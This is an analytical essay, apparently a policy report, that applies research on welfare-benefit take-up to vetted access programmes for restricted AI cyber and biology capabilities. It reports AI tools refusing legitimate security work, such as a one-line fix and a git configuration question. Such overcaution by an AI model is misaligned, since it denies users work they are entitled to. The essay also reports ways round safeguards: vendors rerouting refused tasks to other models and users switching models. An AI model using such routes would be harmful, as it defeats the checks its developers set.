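The easiest alternative is to keep using the public model and accept its refusals. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a software engineer describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to look for easy security improvements in their own product. It found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. The engineer had read the requirements for an exemption and objected to waiting several business days, verifying their identity and losing data-retention exemptions with no guarantee of approval.

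In the model, those are a high *A*, a lower *R* and an uncertain *p*, set against the value of a one-line fix. The engineer wrote that such blocks had happened before, so the gain over a year would be larger than this one case suggests, though still far smaller than a penetration tester's. Anthropic says that patching known flaws needs no special access, so either the filter made a mistake here or a flaw the model has just found does not count as known. Better filters would help people like this engineer more than a simpler form would.

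A rival's public model may be no better. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reported that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading developers' models. But models differ in what they refuse. TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) reports that some vendors now take advantage of this with products that pass a task to another model when the first one refuses it. A coalition of 15 vendors has proposed a common design that makes the models interchangeable. Customers of such products get an alternative without having to look for one, which raises *O* for people who would never have compared models themselves.

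Restricted access may still be useful to a researcher who already uses a rival's model. TechTarget also reported tests by the security company Palo Alto Networks in which no single model detected more than 40 percent of vulnerabilities, and the major models overlapped surprisingly little in what they found. Two models that each find 40 percent, with no overlap, find 80 percent together. Models can complement each other in a way that cash benefits do not, so for a team that wants to find as many flaws as possible, access to a second strong model could be worth almost as much as access to the first.

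Open-weight models are a stronger substitute because nobody has to approve their use. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, describes an example in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). After autonomous AI agents broke into its systems, its staff tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on the company's own machines. With AI, the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

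The switch also kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials on Hugging Face's systems, which vetted access to a hosted model could not have done. If confidentiality matters enough, *O* can exceed *R*, and then no researcher would apply, no matter how good the odds or how short the form. Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an incident, but said it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models.

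How well GLM-5.2 substitutes for the restricted models is uncertain. IANS Research's *Vulnerability-Finding AI Races Toward Commodity Status* (2026) described GLM-5.2's bug-hunting results as "purportedly" comparable to those of Anthropic's Mythos. Hugging Face found it good enough to analyse an attack, but finding new flaws is a different task. The comparison with Mythos also dates from July, and both companies have released stronger restricted models since then.

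Hugging Face is also unusually well placed to run a large model. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* argues that building and running frontier-class models in-house is unrealistic for most security teams, given the cost of hardware and expertise. A small team may therefore have a low *O* and much to gain from vetted access, even though the model it would need is free to download. Cisco Talos recommends that organisations track how often models refuse their requests. A team that did so could estimate its gain from vetted access before deciding whether to apply.

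Some researchers may not want to use AI. They might enjoy finding flaws by hand, distrust the AI's results or spend so long checking them that the tool saves no time. For them, *R* − *O* is zero or negative, and they resemble the eligible people who say they can manage without a benefit. A developer could not tell from its records whether a researcher didn't want access or gave up on the form.

### Prices and subsidies

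Researchers approved for an AI programme usually have to pay to use it, whereas approval for a cash benefit brings money. Lower prices raise *R*, and there is a case for subsidising access even when researchers are nearly indifferent to it. In McQuillan and Moore's model, workers who claim only because the benefit is slightly larger gain almost nothing, because for them it barely outweighs the hassle. A researcher who only just decides to apply also gains almost nothing. But if that researcher finds a flaw and somebody fixes it, everyone who runs the software is safer, and the researcher doesn't take those people into account when deciding whether to apply.

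OpenAI has cut prices for two groups, the first of which is government. Under an agreement announced in OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), US federal, state, local and tribal bodies pay half the usual price for what they use and no licence fee, which is normally $15 per user per month. Every verified government body will also get approval for Daybreak Blue, but must still request Red and pay the standard commercial price for it.

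Guaranteed approval may matter as much as the discount. In the first example, the researcher whose alternative saved 25 hours expected to gain only 10.5 hours from an application that took 12 hours. If approval were certain, the expected gain would rise to 15 hours, so applying would make sense. Government defenders who need Red get neither the guarantee nor the discount, although, judging by the August test, they may have the most to gain.

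The second group is defenders with little money. In September, OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised Daybreak access and support for organisations such as water utilities, electric grid operators, community banks, nonprofits and maintainers of open-source software. The programme started in the United States, and OpenAI aimed for recipients to use the subsidy within six months. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak* notes that the money is credit for OpenAI's products. A utility cannot spend it on a rival's model or on hiring an analyst, so it may be worth less to recipients than the same sum in cash.

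The subsidy also requires a separate application. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* asks organisations what they protect and how the credits would help, and warns that applying guarantees neither funding nor access to the models. An organisation that cannot afford the normal price needs both funding and access. If it had a 70 percent chance of getting each, independently, its chance of getting both would be 49 percent. An expected gain of 21 hours would then fall to 14.7. If the second form added three hours to the original 12, applying would take 15 hours and no longer be worthwhile. These odds are invented, but they show how a generous subsidy could fail to attract the organisations it is for.

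Credits do little for an organisation that has nobody to use them. OpenAI accepts that access is useful only with training and support, and it is running a pilot that combines them with a US information-sharing centre for state and local governments. Earlier, after attacks on US water systems, it offered affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits, along with Daybreak access and technical help. According to the company, teams used that support to check code, develop patches and confirm fixes without interrupting the water supply.

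Six months is a short time to learn a new tool and build it into daily work, especially if the organisation expects to pay full price afterwards. But it also means the target is due in early March 2027. If OpenAI then published how much of the credit each kind of organisation had used, the figures would be the closest equivalent yet to the Austrian estimate of 52 percent, which measured take-up by the money claimed.

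## Information, reminders and help with applying

A researcher who would gain a lot from access to restricted AI capabilities still has to hear about the programme and complete the application. Surveys separate these two obstacles poorly, because people who have never looked into a benefit cannot say how hard it would be to claim. Economists can separate them better with experiments, telling one group of eligible people about a benefit, telling a second group and also helping them apply, and leaving a third group alone.

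### Telling people, and helping them apply

*Take-Up and Targeting* (Finkelstein and Notowidigdo, 2019) reports such an experiment in Pennsylvania with about 30,000 people aged 60 or over. All of them were enrolled in Medicaid and probably qualified for food assistance, but did not receive it. One group received a letter saying that they probably qualified and giving the state agency's phone number, with a reminder postcard eight weeks later if they had not called. Another group received almost the same letter and postcard, but with a nonprofit's phone number. The nonprofit's staff filled in callers' applications over the phone, advised them on documents and submitted the applications. The table shows the results after nine months.

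| Group | Applied | Enrolled | Cost per person contacted | Cost per extra enrollee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contact | 8% | 6% | None | None |
| Information | 15% | 11% | $1 | $20 |
| Information and help | 24% | 18% | $7 | $60 |

The $60 average includes people who would have enrolled after a letter alone. Adding help cost another $6 per person contacted and enrolled about 7 more people in every 100, so each additional enrollment cost about $85.

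About 30 percent of each contacted group called the number. Among the callers, 31 percent applied if the number led to the state agency and 60 percent if it led to the nonprofit. These people knew about the benefit and were interested enough to call, so the application itself must have been the obstacle for many of them. The state rejected about a quarter of applications in every group, which suggests help mainly got more people to apply. Leaving out the postcard cut responses by about a fifth, probably because some people had forgotten the letter or put it aside.

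In a 2008 trial with the tax preparation company H&R Block in Ohio and North Carolina, Bettinger and colleagues tested two ways to increase applications for federal student aid. Some clients received an estimate of the aid they could get and encouragement to fill in the application themselves. For others, software answered about two-thirds of the questions from the client's tax return, and a tax professional asked the rest. A systematic review by Daigneault, Ouimet and colleagues (2025), *How effective are behavioral interventions to increase the take-up of social benefits?*, reports that this help raised completed applications by 16 percentage points among 788 high-school seniors and recent graduates, and by 20 to 27 points among more than 14,000 independent adults. It reports no significant change in either group from the estimates alone.

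Help seems to work best when it includes submitting the application. In a California trial by Schanzenbach, also in the review, H&R Block staff filled in food-assistance applications for low-income clients. Take-up did not rise significantly when clients had to take the printed form to the county office, but it rose by 18 percentage points when the company filed the form and the county phoned the client. Mueller and Yannelis tested less intensive help with 7,319 student-loan borrowers. Emailing them a prefilled application to sign electronically raised enrolment in income-based repayment plans by 34 points.

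Castell, Gurgand and colleagues (2024), in *Take-up of Social Benefits: Experimental Evidence from France*, covered 15 benefits. They invited half of about 54,000 job seekers to an hour-long meeting with a social worker, who checked what they could claim and could start some of the applications on the spot. About 21 percent of those invited attended. In the control group, 26.7 percent began receiving a new benefit within six months, and attending a meeting raised that by 8.15 points, or 31 percent. In a separate experiment with 40,000 job seekers, they emailed half of them a link to an online simulator that estimated their entitlements. Of those emailed, 18 percent completed a simulation, and most of these seemed eligible for at least one benefit. But the email raised take-up by only 0.29 points, which was not statistically significant.

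The contrast between 31 percent and nothing is exaggerated. The first figure is the effect on people who attended a meeting, while the second is an average over everyone who got the email, including those who ignored it. Across everyone invited, the invitation to a meeting raised new take-up by 1.74 points. The simulator experiment also used a broader measure that includes people who were already receiving a benefit. On that measure, the invitation's effect was 0.68 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from the email's effect.

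Comparisons within the meetings provide better evidence for the value of help. About half of the meetings covered health benefits, which another agency runs, so the social worker could explain them but not start an application. Take-up of health benefits did not rise significantly. Among the benefits for which the social worker could start an application, the effect was larger for those with longer forms.

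### Tax-credit letters that worked, and some that did not

Information can work well when people have little left to do. Bhargava and Manoli studied about 35,000 Californians who had filed a tax return for 2009, seemed to qualify for the Earned Income Tax Credit, and had not responded to a first notice about it. They were sent different versions of a second mailing. According to What Works Growth's *Toolkit*, 14 percent claimed after a dense notice with a complex worksheet, and 23 percent after a simple notice with a simple worksheet. When the mailing also showed the size of the benefit, 31 percent claimed. Because everyone got a second mailing, these figures measure the effect of wording and layout but not how many people would have claimed without one.

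Because of a computer error in 2005, some eligible taxpayers never received the notice, which made it possible to measure its effect. Manoli and Turner found that the notice raised claims by nearly 80 percent among taxpayers without children and by almost 45 percent among those with children. The effect faded quickly. Only about 20 percent of the taxpayers without children claimed the credit on their next return, so most apparently needed another reminder.

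*Can Nudges Increase Take-Up of the EITC?* (Linos, Prohofsky and colleagues, 2022) reports six trials from 2018 and 2019 that tried to reach Californians who might not be filing tax returns. The samples ranged from 38,000 to 1.08 million households. A nonprofit, the state tax agency and county welfare offices sent 21 versions of a letter or text message, while control groups received nothing. Some versions gave the average credit or an estimate of the household's own, and some gave details of free help with tax returns. None had a meaningful effect on filing or on claiming the credit.

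About 10 percent of recipients clicked the links in the texts, so people did see the messages. Linos and colleagues think the task was too large for a message to make a difference. The taxpayers in Bhargava and Manoli's study had already filed and only had to return a worksheet, whereas many of these households would have had to file a tax return, some for the first time. People whose messages mentioned help also had to arrange it themselves.

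### Why effects shrink at scale

The review by Daigneault and colleagues covers 93 interventions in 35 field experiments, 30 of them in the United States. Of the 20 studies that measured take-up, 16 found an increase, but 13 of the 25 that measured applications found no significant effect. Help with applying produced a significant increase in 9 of 15 tests, and presenting information more clearly or persuasively did so in 14 of 23. These counts are a poor guide to the size of the effects, because a very large trial can detect a tiny effect. The studies differed too much for the reviewers to calculate an average effect.

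Several of the largest studies found almost no effect, while others found that take-up more than doubled. The reviewers suspect publication bias, meaning that journals are more likely to publish positive results. Some of the shrinkage may therefore come from small trials that overstated the effect.

Small trials and national campaigns also reach different people. According to the OECD, simple interventions work best on people already in contact with the government, for example through tax filings or another benefit. Small trials often start with such people because an agency has their addresses and can tell that they probably qualify. A national campaign also has to reach everyone else. In a trial with 1.8 million people who had not filed a tax return the year before, a letter from the US tax authority raised tax-credit claims by only 0.3 percentage points. If each letter cost a dollar, as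 in Pennsylvania, each extra claim cost about $330, compared with $20 there.

Help also tends to become less intensive as programmes grow. Avery and colleagues tested text messages about applying to college and for student aid, both in Texas and nationally. In Texas, the students' own school counsellors followed up, and completed aid applications rose by 4 to 5 percentage points among 21,001 students. In the national trial of 70,285 students, remote advisers replied by text, and completion did not change significantly.

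Information can raise take-up even in large programmes. In a trial with about 53,000 households that seemed to qualify for cheaper care, letters from Belgium's largest health insurer raised take-up by 10 to 15 percentage points. Leroy (2024), in *Raising Take-up of Welfare Programs*, studied a national reform of a French benefit for low-paid workers and found that information raised participation, while a more generous benefit did not. The finding on generosity is a reason for caution about the evidence from Washington State that people claim larger benefits more often.

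### What a blocked user learns

AI developers can tell users about an access programme at the moment a safeguard blocks them, which few benefit agencies can do. Helton (2026) describes an example from April in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*. Claude Code refused a request about configuration options in git, a tool that tracks changes to code. The error message gave cyber restrictions as the reason, named the Cyber Verification Program and linked to its application form. Helton applied and was approved a few days later.

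Nearly everyone who reads such a message should know that the programme exists, though this is one user's account of one product. Hotard and colleagues ran a closely matching trial with 935 immigrants in New York who were registering online for help with citizenship applications. Some saw a final screen with a notice that they probably qualified for a fee waiver and links to places that could help. This raised the citizenship application rate by 9 percentage points.

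In a related trial with 1,347 people who had registered with the same state programme, Hainmueller and colleagues tested further outreach, including letters, texts, travel cards and phone calls. Applications did not rise significantly compared with no further contact. Daigneault and colleagues think this may be partly because everyone had already received a message about eligibility and local help. Another announcement to researchers who have already seen the block message might also add little, although, judging by the Pennsylvania postcard, a reminder would probably bring in some who meant to apply.

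The message could also be better. The Pennsylvania letter began with "Good news!" and gave a typical monthly benefit, whereas Helton's error message described the request as an apparent violation of Anthropic's usage policy. It did not mention what approval would allow, how long the form takes or whether the user was likely to qualify. It also suggested switching to an older Claude model if the refusals continued, which is quicker than applying and may be all that some users need.

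Bhargava and Manoli's results suggest that a clearer message could matter a good deal even if everyone already sees the link, but the message would have to name the right tier. A penetration tester who applied for Defense Access after reading that it removes blocks would probably be disappointed, since that tier still blocked most tasks in Anthropic's test.

The software engineer who read the requirements after being blocked objected to the wait and the identity check, so better wording would not have changed the engineer's mind. That engineer resembles the Pennsylvanians who called the state agency but never applied. For people like them, the experiments suggest that help with the form, or a shorter form, would work better than more publicity.

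### Researchers who never see the message

Some researchers were refused before the programme existed and stopped asking. Others have never sent a request that would trigger a block, because they expect a refusal or use another company's model. A third group knows about the programme but assumes it is only for large companies. The table matches each group, and the users who do see the message, with the closest experiments.

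| Researchers | Closest experiment | Result there | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the block message | New York fee-waiver screen; Pennsylvania callers | Applications up 9 points; help nearly doubled the share of callers who applied | Help with the form |
| Gave up earlier | Pennsylvania letters; second tax-credit mailing | Enrolment up 5 points; response from 14% to 31%, depending on the version | A clear email and a reminder |
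| Never tried | Californian households that did not file returns | No effect | Personal help |
| Think they would not qualify | French simulator; Swedish pensioners | No significant effect; applications up about 9 points | Clear criteria and a quick eligibility check |

The developer can most easily reach the researchers who gave up, because it may still have their email addresses and a record of the blocked requests. No list identifies the researchers who never tried, so they are the hardest to reach. The Californian result may be too pessimistic for this second group, because security professionals are used to online forms and probably find an access application less daunting than a poor household finds its first tax return.

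Encouraging people who doubt that they qualify can lead to many unsuccessful applications, as Engström and colleagues' Swedish trial with about 91,000 single pensioners shows. In the control group, 1.4 percent applied for a housing allowance. A letter explaining who could get it raised the application rate by about 9 percentage points but receipt by only about 4, so fewer than half of the extra applications led to a payment. If a developer told every blocked user that they might qualify, it could fill its review queue with people it would reject. Anthropic's reviews for Red Team Access are already slow. A simulator like the French one would screen out some of these people, but it needs fixed rules, and both developers still rely on judgement.

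### What an equivalent trial would look like

A developer could run the most useful trial on accounts that its cyber safeguards have blocked, by randomly giving them one of four treatments:

1. the current block message;
2. a rewritten message that names the tier which would allow the request, the evidence needed and the time the form takes;
3. the rewritten message and a reminder email a week later;
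4. the rewritten message, the reminder, and a form that the developer has prefilled from the account, with a person available to help finish it.

Comparing each treatment with the one before it would separate the effects of wording, reminders and help. The developer should count approvals and regular use three months later as well as applications, because a treatment could attract many applicants who are rejected or never use their access. It should also assign whole organisations to a treatment, since colleagues talk to each other and one administrator may apply for a team. Castell and colleagues assigned whole employment agencies in the simulator experiment for a similar reason.

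The trial does not need to be very large. If 10 percent of blocked accounts apply now, detecting a rise to 15 percent would take about 700 accounts in each group, and detecting a rise to 12 percent would take about 3,800. These figures assume the usual 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. The trial would need more accounts if it assigned whole organisations to groups instead of individual accounts.

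The help would need limits because some blocked accounts belong to attackers. Staff could explain which documents an applicant needs, but coaching applicants on how to describe their work would make vetting easier to fool. The developer would need to check whether the extra users approved through this help misuse their access more often than other users.

A trial on blocked accounts would miss everyone who never tried. An outside group could reach them by repeating the Pennsylvania design with a list of open-source maintainers or members of a professional association. A third would receive no contact, a third an email, and a third an email plus half an hour with an adviser. If the email alone raised applications nearly as much as the email with help, lack of awareness would be the main problem. OpenAI could also learn from its pilot that combines access with training for state and local governments.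 If more organisations want to join than it can serve at once, it could choose the order by lottery and compare early joiners with those still waiting.

The benefits trials suggest that, among researchers who already know about a programme, help with applying would raise take-up more than information would, but only if the helper can do the difficult steps. A developer can prefill a name, an employer and account details, but it cannot obtain an employer's approval or set up the applicant's security key. If those are the steps that stop people, an adviser may achieve as little as the French social workers did with health benefits.

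## Paperwork, identity checks and security requirements

To get restricted AI access, researchers have to prove who they are, secure their accounts and often get their employer's agreement. An adviser can help with the forms but cannot waive these requirements. Research on benefits helps to classify such burdens and gives some evidence about which of them deter people.

### Learning, compliance and psychological costs

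*Administrative Burden* (Moynihan, Herd and Harvey, 2014) divides the burdens of dealing with a government programme into three kinds. Learning costs come from finding out that a programme exists, what it offers and whether one qualifies. Compliance costs come from completing forms, supplying documents and answering officials' demands. Psychological costs include stigma, stress and the loss of autonomy people feel when an official directs them.

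The evidence is strongest for compliance costs. In one survey of people who probably qualified for US food assistance but did not receive it, 40 percent mentioned the paperwork and 37 percent the difficulty of finding time to apply. Other studies found that participation fell when programmes required proof of income or an interview in person. Fingerprinting, the closest of these requirements to the identity checks that AI developers use, also lowered the share of food-assistance applicants who completed their applications. The categories overlap here, because fingerprinting is an application requirement that takes little time, but Moynihan and colleagues list it under psychological costs because officials normally demand fingerprints from people they suspect of a crime.

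Public-administration researchers reserve the term "red tape" for rules that impose a burden without a legitimate purpose. An identity check on somebody who wants to write exploits clearly has a purpose, so the burden can be justified. But an agency can often meet the same purpose by doing more of the work itself. For example, Wisconsin once required some Medicaid applicants to document that they could not get health insurance through an employer, but the state later looked this up in a private database.

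### Why removing one barrier may do little

In *The take up of social benefits*, Currie concludes that automatic enrolment raises take-up, whereas removing a single barrier often has little effect. Medicare Part B, which covers outpatient care for older Americans, charges a premium, yet take-up is almost 100 percent because people are enrolled automatically and have to fill in a form to decline. More recently, Moynihan reports in *Can We Automate the Safety Net?* that new enrolments in health insurance fell by 33 percent when Massachusetts suspended automatic enrolment. That is roughly ten times the effect of providing information and assistance.

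Medicaid for pregnant women shows that removing barriers can achieve little. Before the welfare reforms of the 1990s, women on cash welfare qualified automatically, while other poor women had to apply. States tried to make applying easier by shortening the form, dropping the interview, placing staff in hospitals and covering women while their applications were pending. Currie and a co-author found that these measures had no consistent effect.

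One possible reason is that barriers overlap. Suppose a long form puts off 40 of 100 eligible women, and the same 40 also lack the documents they would have to attach. Shortening the form would then enrol none of them, even though all 40 could truthfully call its length an obstacle.

Kühner and Chou (2023) compared paperwork with stigma as reasons for not claiming benefits in *To Claim or Not to Claim*. They surveyed 3,299 people aged 65 or over in Hong Kong who each qualified for one of three means-tested benefits. Between 11 and 14 percent did not receive it. In all three schemes, non-take-up was more common among people who thought applying was a lot of trouble. Stigma predicted non-take-up only in the two schemes with the stricter means tests.

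This supports Currie's view that transaction costs matter more than stigma, but it cannot show how much more. One statement used to measure transaction costs, that applying is "not worth the hassle", nearly restates the decision not to apply. People may also have come to see the process as difficult after deciding against it. The estimates are also very imprecise. In the strictest scheme, each extra point on the five-point transaction-cost scale was associated with 95 times the odds of non-take-up, with a confidence interval from 20 to 460.

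Hong Kong also tried a limited form of automatic enrolment. In 2018 the government added a higher tier to its old-age allowance and moved existing recipients into it if their records showed they qualified, unless they returned a slip to decline. Take-up of the higher tier was about 89 percent, compared with 86 and 87 percent for the other two benefits. The difference is small, and the schemes also differ in other ways.

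Automatic enrolment is the remedy with the best evidence in benefits research, but AI developers could use it mainly for people they have already vetted. Anthropic could, for example, offer Red Team Access to a testing firm that has Defense Access and appears in a public register of accredited testers. A developer cannot enrol everyone who qualifies, as Medicare does, because it usually has no record of who they are until they apply.

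### Anthropic's cyber application

Applicants to the Cyber Verification Program need a paid account, and the account type limits which tier they can request. Anthropic also requires organisations to confirm that they have certain security controls.

| Tier | Who may apply | Accounts | Security controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Any paid plan | Multi-factor login; API keys replaced at least every seven days |
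| Red Team Access | Organisations | Enterprise and API | Phishing-resistant login; API keys replaced at least every seven days; company-domain accounts; company-controlled devices; limits on outbound network traffic; background checks |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Enterprise and API | Everything for Red Team Access, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |

An API key is a secret code that lets a program use the model. Phishing-resistant login uses credentials that a fake website cannot capture, such as those on a physical security key.

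Individuals need a physical government photo ID, and a phone with a camera in case Anthropic asks for a live selfie. They then describe their security work and accept the terms. This process will probably be familiar to people who have opened a bank account online, and it requires much less than many benefit offices do.

A person applying for an organisation supplies the same identification, along with the organisation's legal name, address and business registration number. Anthropic accepts one application per organisation, and only an owner or administrator of the account can submit it. A security researcher at a large company therefore cannot apply alone. Anthropic treats a company's Claude account and its developer account as separate organisations, so a company that wants access on both must apply twice.

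Red Team Access requires further evidence, which depends on the applicant:

- **In-house teams** have to prove that their company has a security programme. They can use the cybersecurity section of its annual report, a recognised security certificate or audit report, or a paid bug bounty programme that has run for at least 12 months. They also name the team and its lead, give its approximate size, and confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves every test in advance. Finally, they show the team's skill through professional certifications, published work or a redacted test report.
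- **Testing firms** need only one credential in the firm's own name. It can be a testing accreditation, full membership of an international forum of incident-response teams, a recent credit for discovering a catalogued vulnerability, or authority to assign catalogue numbers to vulnerabilities.
- **Smaller testing firms without such a credential** need a business registration at least a year old, public information about their services, two certified testers, and a redacted contract, report or client reference from the past 12 months.

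An established testing firm can probably gather its evidence in minutes. An in-house team has more to collect, but most of it should already exist at a large company. A company with no certificate, no suitable annual report and no bug bounty programme would have to pass an outside audit or run a bug bounty for a year, so for that company the requirement is more like a condition of eligibility than paperwork.

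### Conditions after approval

All approved users must also let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse. An organisation that already has an exemption for the Fable or Mythos models can keep it for internal work. Anthropic is preparing a system that will let eligible organisations store the data in cloud infrastructure they control.

From December 15, 2026, Defense Access will also require phishing-resistant login and will no longer permit long-lived API keys. Anthropic recommends that organisations switch to a system that automatically verifies their software's identity and issues it short-lived credentials.

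Client work needs a separate approval. Each tier covers an organisation's own code, products and infrastructure, as well as independent bug bounty research. A firm that wants to use Claude on behalf of customers must first join the programme and then register each service it offers, with a company officer's sign-off. A penetration-testing firm, whose business is client work, therefore needs to register its services as well as get approval for Red Team Access.

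Finally, some customers have to switch the access on. It starts automatically on individual and Team plans, but an Enterprise administrator has to assign it to a role, and a developer account administrator has to assign it to a workspace. Customers who use Claude through Google's agent platform also have to accept an addendum and turn on data sharing for each model and location.

After an administrator has enabled Daybreak, OpenAI also requires users of its coding tool Codex to turn on a switch, which is off by default, before making a request. A researcher with approval and an administrator's permission could forget the switch and conclude from the next refusal that the programme does not work.

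### OpenAI's cyber route for individuals

OpenAI lets individuals apply for Daybreak Blue but requires more of them than Anthropic does for Defense Access. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, the process includes a government ID check and know-your-customer checks. Applicants also need an eligible paid plan, OpenAI's strictest account-security setting and a physical security key. Passkeys stored on a phone or in a password manager do not qualify, nor do some models of physical key.

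OpenAI does not let applicants start the identity check until they have the plan, the security setting and the key. The key is therefore part of the cost of applying, even for a researcher who thinks the chance of approval is only 50 percent. Many security professionals already own a suitable key, and it remains useful for other accounts, so their loss is small if they are rejected. But OpenAI could easily remove the risk by checking identity first and requiring the key just before it switches on access.

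Employees cannot take the individual route with a work account if their company manages it through an Enterprise plan or has claimed its email domain, because the security setting is unavailable on those accounts. Their organisation has to apply instead. Any user can start that application, but an administrator has to approve and submit it. One approval then covers both the API and OpenAI's own products, so companies don't have to apply twice, as they do with Anthropic.

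### Biology applications go through institutions

OpenAI's biology programmes are designed for organisations. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets out the terms for using OpenAI's general models with fewer restrictions. Applicants must prove their identity, their affiliation and their authority to apply, and their research must fit the institution's mission. On the form, the organisation also confirms that it has channels for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders, and a named person who oversees access. The organisation must notify OpenAI within 24 hours of suspected misuse or unauthorised access.

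The legal terms go further than those of an ordinary subscription. The organisation agrees to cover OpenAI's costs if someone violates the terms while using the access and a third party makes a claim. Government bodies are exempt if the law forbids them to agree to this. The person who signs declares that they have the authority to do so and have obtained every internal approval.

GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's specialised biology model, has separate application routes. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, organisations with Enterprise or Business agreements can apply, and laboratories at US universities can apply through their principal investigator, the scientist who leads the lab. If the university already has an Enterprise agreement, the lab must go through the university's administrator or OpenAI's account team. An authorised member can submit an institutional application,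 but a verified owner or administrator must then accept the terms, acknowledge the price and authorise activation. The older special access programme for life science is narrower, because institutions must request an application from their OpenAI account representative.

An unaffiliated biologist has few ways to get access to restricted AI capabilities. The most promising is OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program*, which offers free use of GPT-Rosalind to "researchers, public health teams, and mission-driven organizations" working on defensive applications. Kindora, a directory of funders, lists "other qualified research teams" among those who could apply in June, alongside universities, nonprofits and companies. Neither description makes clear whether a person working alone is eligible, and a biologist whose project has nothing to do with public health or biodefence would not fit either way.

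It is less clear whether life scientists without an institution can apply to Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program. IntuitionLabs, a vendor that advises life-science companies on AI, described it as invite-only when Mythos 5.1 was current, but life scientists can now apply. Anthropic's discounted team plan for scientists requires a principal investigator at an academic or nonprofit institution. Any researcher can apply to a separate programme for up to $50,000 in credits per project, but the credits pay for more usage and do not make the researcher a vetted user. Approval for cyber work does not lift the biology safeguards either.

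An independent security researcher with a passport and a security key can therefore apply to either company, while an equally skilled independent biologist may have to join a laboratory first, a requirement that help with the form would not remove.

### Who has to agree inside an organisation

Professionals are probably better than most benefit claimants at dealing with paperwork. Many security teams already collect audit evidence for customers, and biologists apply for grants and safety approvals. An organisation can also apply once for everyone who will use the access, which means less work per person.

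Suppose an application takes 40 hours of staff time for the whole team, and each member can expect to save 10.5 hours, as in the earlier example of a researcher with a good alternative. One researcher would lose time by applying, but a team of four would expect to save 42 hours, slightly more than the application takes. A team of 20 would expect to save 210 hours. Under these assumptions, paperwork that makes applying not worthwhile for a lone researcher hardly matters to a large team.

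Larger companies also have a disadvantage, because more people can refuse the developers' conditions. The table lists some of these conditions and the staff who would probably have to agree to them, though companies divide these responsibilities differently.

| Condition | Staff who may have to agree |
|---|---|
| Data retention | Data-protection staff |
| Liability for misuse of biology access | Lawyers |
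| Price and contract | Procurement |
| Background checks | Human resources |
| Login, device and network requirements | IT and security |
| Submitting the application and switching on access | Account administrator |

If four offices each had an 85 percent chance of approving an application, and their decisions were independent, all four would approve it only 52 percent of the time. In practice the decisions are linked, because a company that already uses the developer's models has probably settled many of the legal and procurement questions, and a cautious company is likely to be cautious in every office. If the four offices always made the same decision, the chance of approval would be 85 percent. The effect of extra sign-offs probably lies between these two cases, but nobody outside the companies can observe it.

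Households claiming benefits face no close equivalent to review by a customer's lawyers. The nearest is needing a document from someone else, such as proof that an employer offers no health insurance. Wisconsin could avoid that obstacle by checking a database, but an AI developer cannot bypass the lawyers, because it needs the customer to accept the terms.

The person who does the work may also gain nothing from it. Currie notes that when benefits are for children or infirm adults, the burden of claiming falls on someone else, who may be less willing to take it on than the beneficiary would be. An administrator who will never use Daybreak is in a similar position, and may think it safer to refuse a request than to be held responsible for a colleague's misuse. Having someone else fill in a researcher's forms therefore makes access easier only if that person has a reason to finish them.

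Some institutions do have a reason to help people apply. US hospitals have to treat women in labour whether or not they can pay, so many opened offices to enrol eligible women in Medicaid. A testing firm that loses contracts because its tools are slower than a competitor's has a similar incentive to complete the application. A university compliance office usually lacks that incentive because it would share the blame for an incident but gain little from a faster experiment. The biology programmes will therefore probably lose more users at internal approval than the cyber programmes will, especially as the biology terms require more from the institution.

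OpenAI could measure part of this loss. Any member of an organisation can start a Daybreak application, but an administrator must submit it, so the company could count the applications that members started but administrators never submitted. Some of those members would have lost interest, but OpenAI could identify them with a short question asking whether they lost interest or their employer said no. The count would still miss researchers who asked their employer first and never started an application.

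### Costs that fall once and costs that recur

Applicants have to meet most of these requirements only once. A researcher proves their identity, buys a security key and describes their work, and an organisation gathers evidence and negotiates approvals. Other requirements continue for as long as somebody uses the access, such as replacing API keys, updating the list of users, reporting incidents and registering each new client service.

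Benefits research suggests that recurring requirements should be considered separately from the first application. Currie reports that participation in food assistance fell when states required people to recertify more often, particularly among single parents and people in rural areas, who probably found recertifying hardest. Participation in a nutrition programme for mothers and young children also fell when it required more frequent office visits. These people already knew about their programme and had completed the first application, so lack of awareness and the original form cannot explain the drop.

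The difference affects whether a researcher should apply. The earlier researcher would save 15 hours a year and had a 70 percent chance of approval, so the expected saving over two years was 21 hours and a 12-hour application was worthwhile. If replacing a key by hand takes ten minutes a week, or nearly nine hours a year, the yearly saving falls to a little over six hours. The expected saving over two years is then about nine hours, so the same 12-hour application is no longer worthwhile.

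That example describes a researcher who runs their own software through the API and replaces keys manually. Someone who uses only the Claude app has no keys to replace, and automatic short-lived credentials require a single setup instead of replacing keys every week. Anthropic's December change could therefore reduce recurring work for organisations that have engineers to set up the new system, but add a difficult first step for those that do not.

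A rule change can also act like a recertification. People who joined OpenAI's programme as individuals had to add a security key by October 1 or lose access, and Defense Access users will face a similar deadline on December 15. Someone who uses the access every day will probably comply promptly. An open-source maintainer who needs it twice a year may not notice the deadline until a request is refused, and must then decide whether they still need access enough to set it up again.

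## Which eligible people the requirements keep out

If an access programme's requirements put off half of the eligible researchers, the harm depends on which half. The harm is small if those researchers would have used the model only twice a year, but it could be large if they are skilled bug hunters with little on their CVs. The take-up rate is the same in both cases. Economists disagree about which people a burdensome application tends to put off, and some argue that a burden can make a programme work better.

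### How a burden could improve a programme

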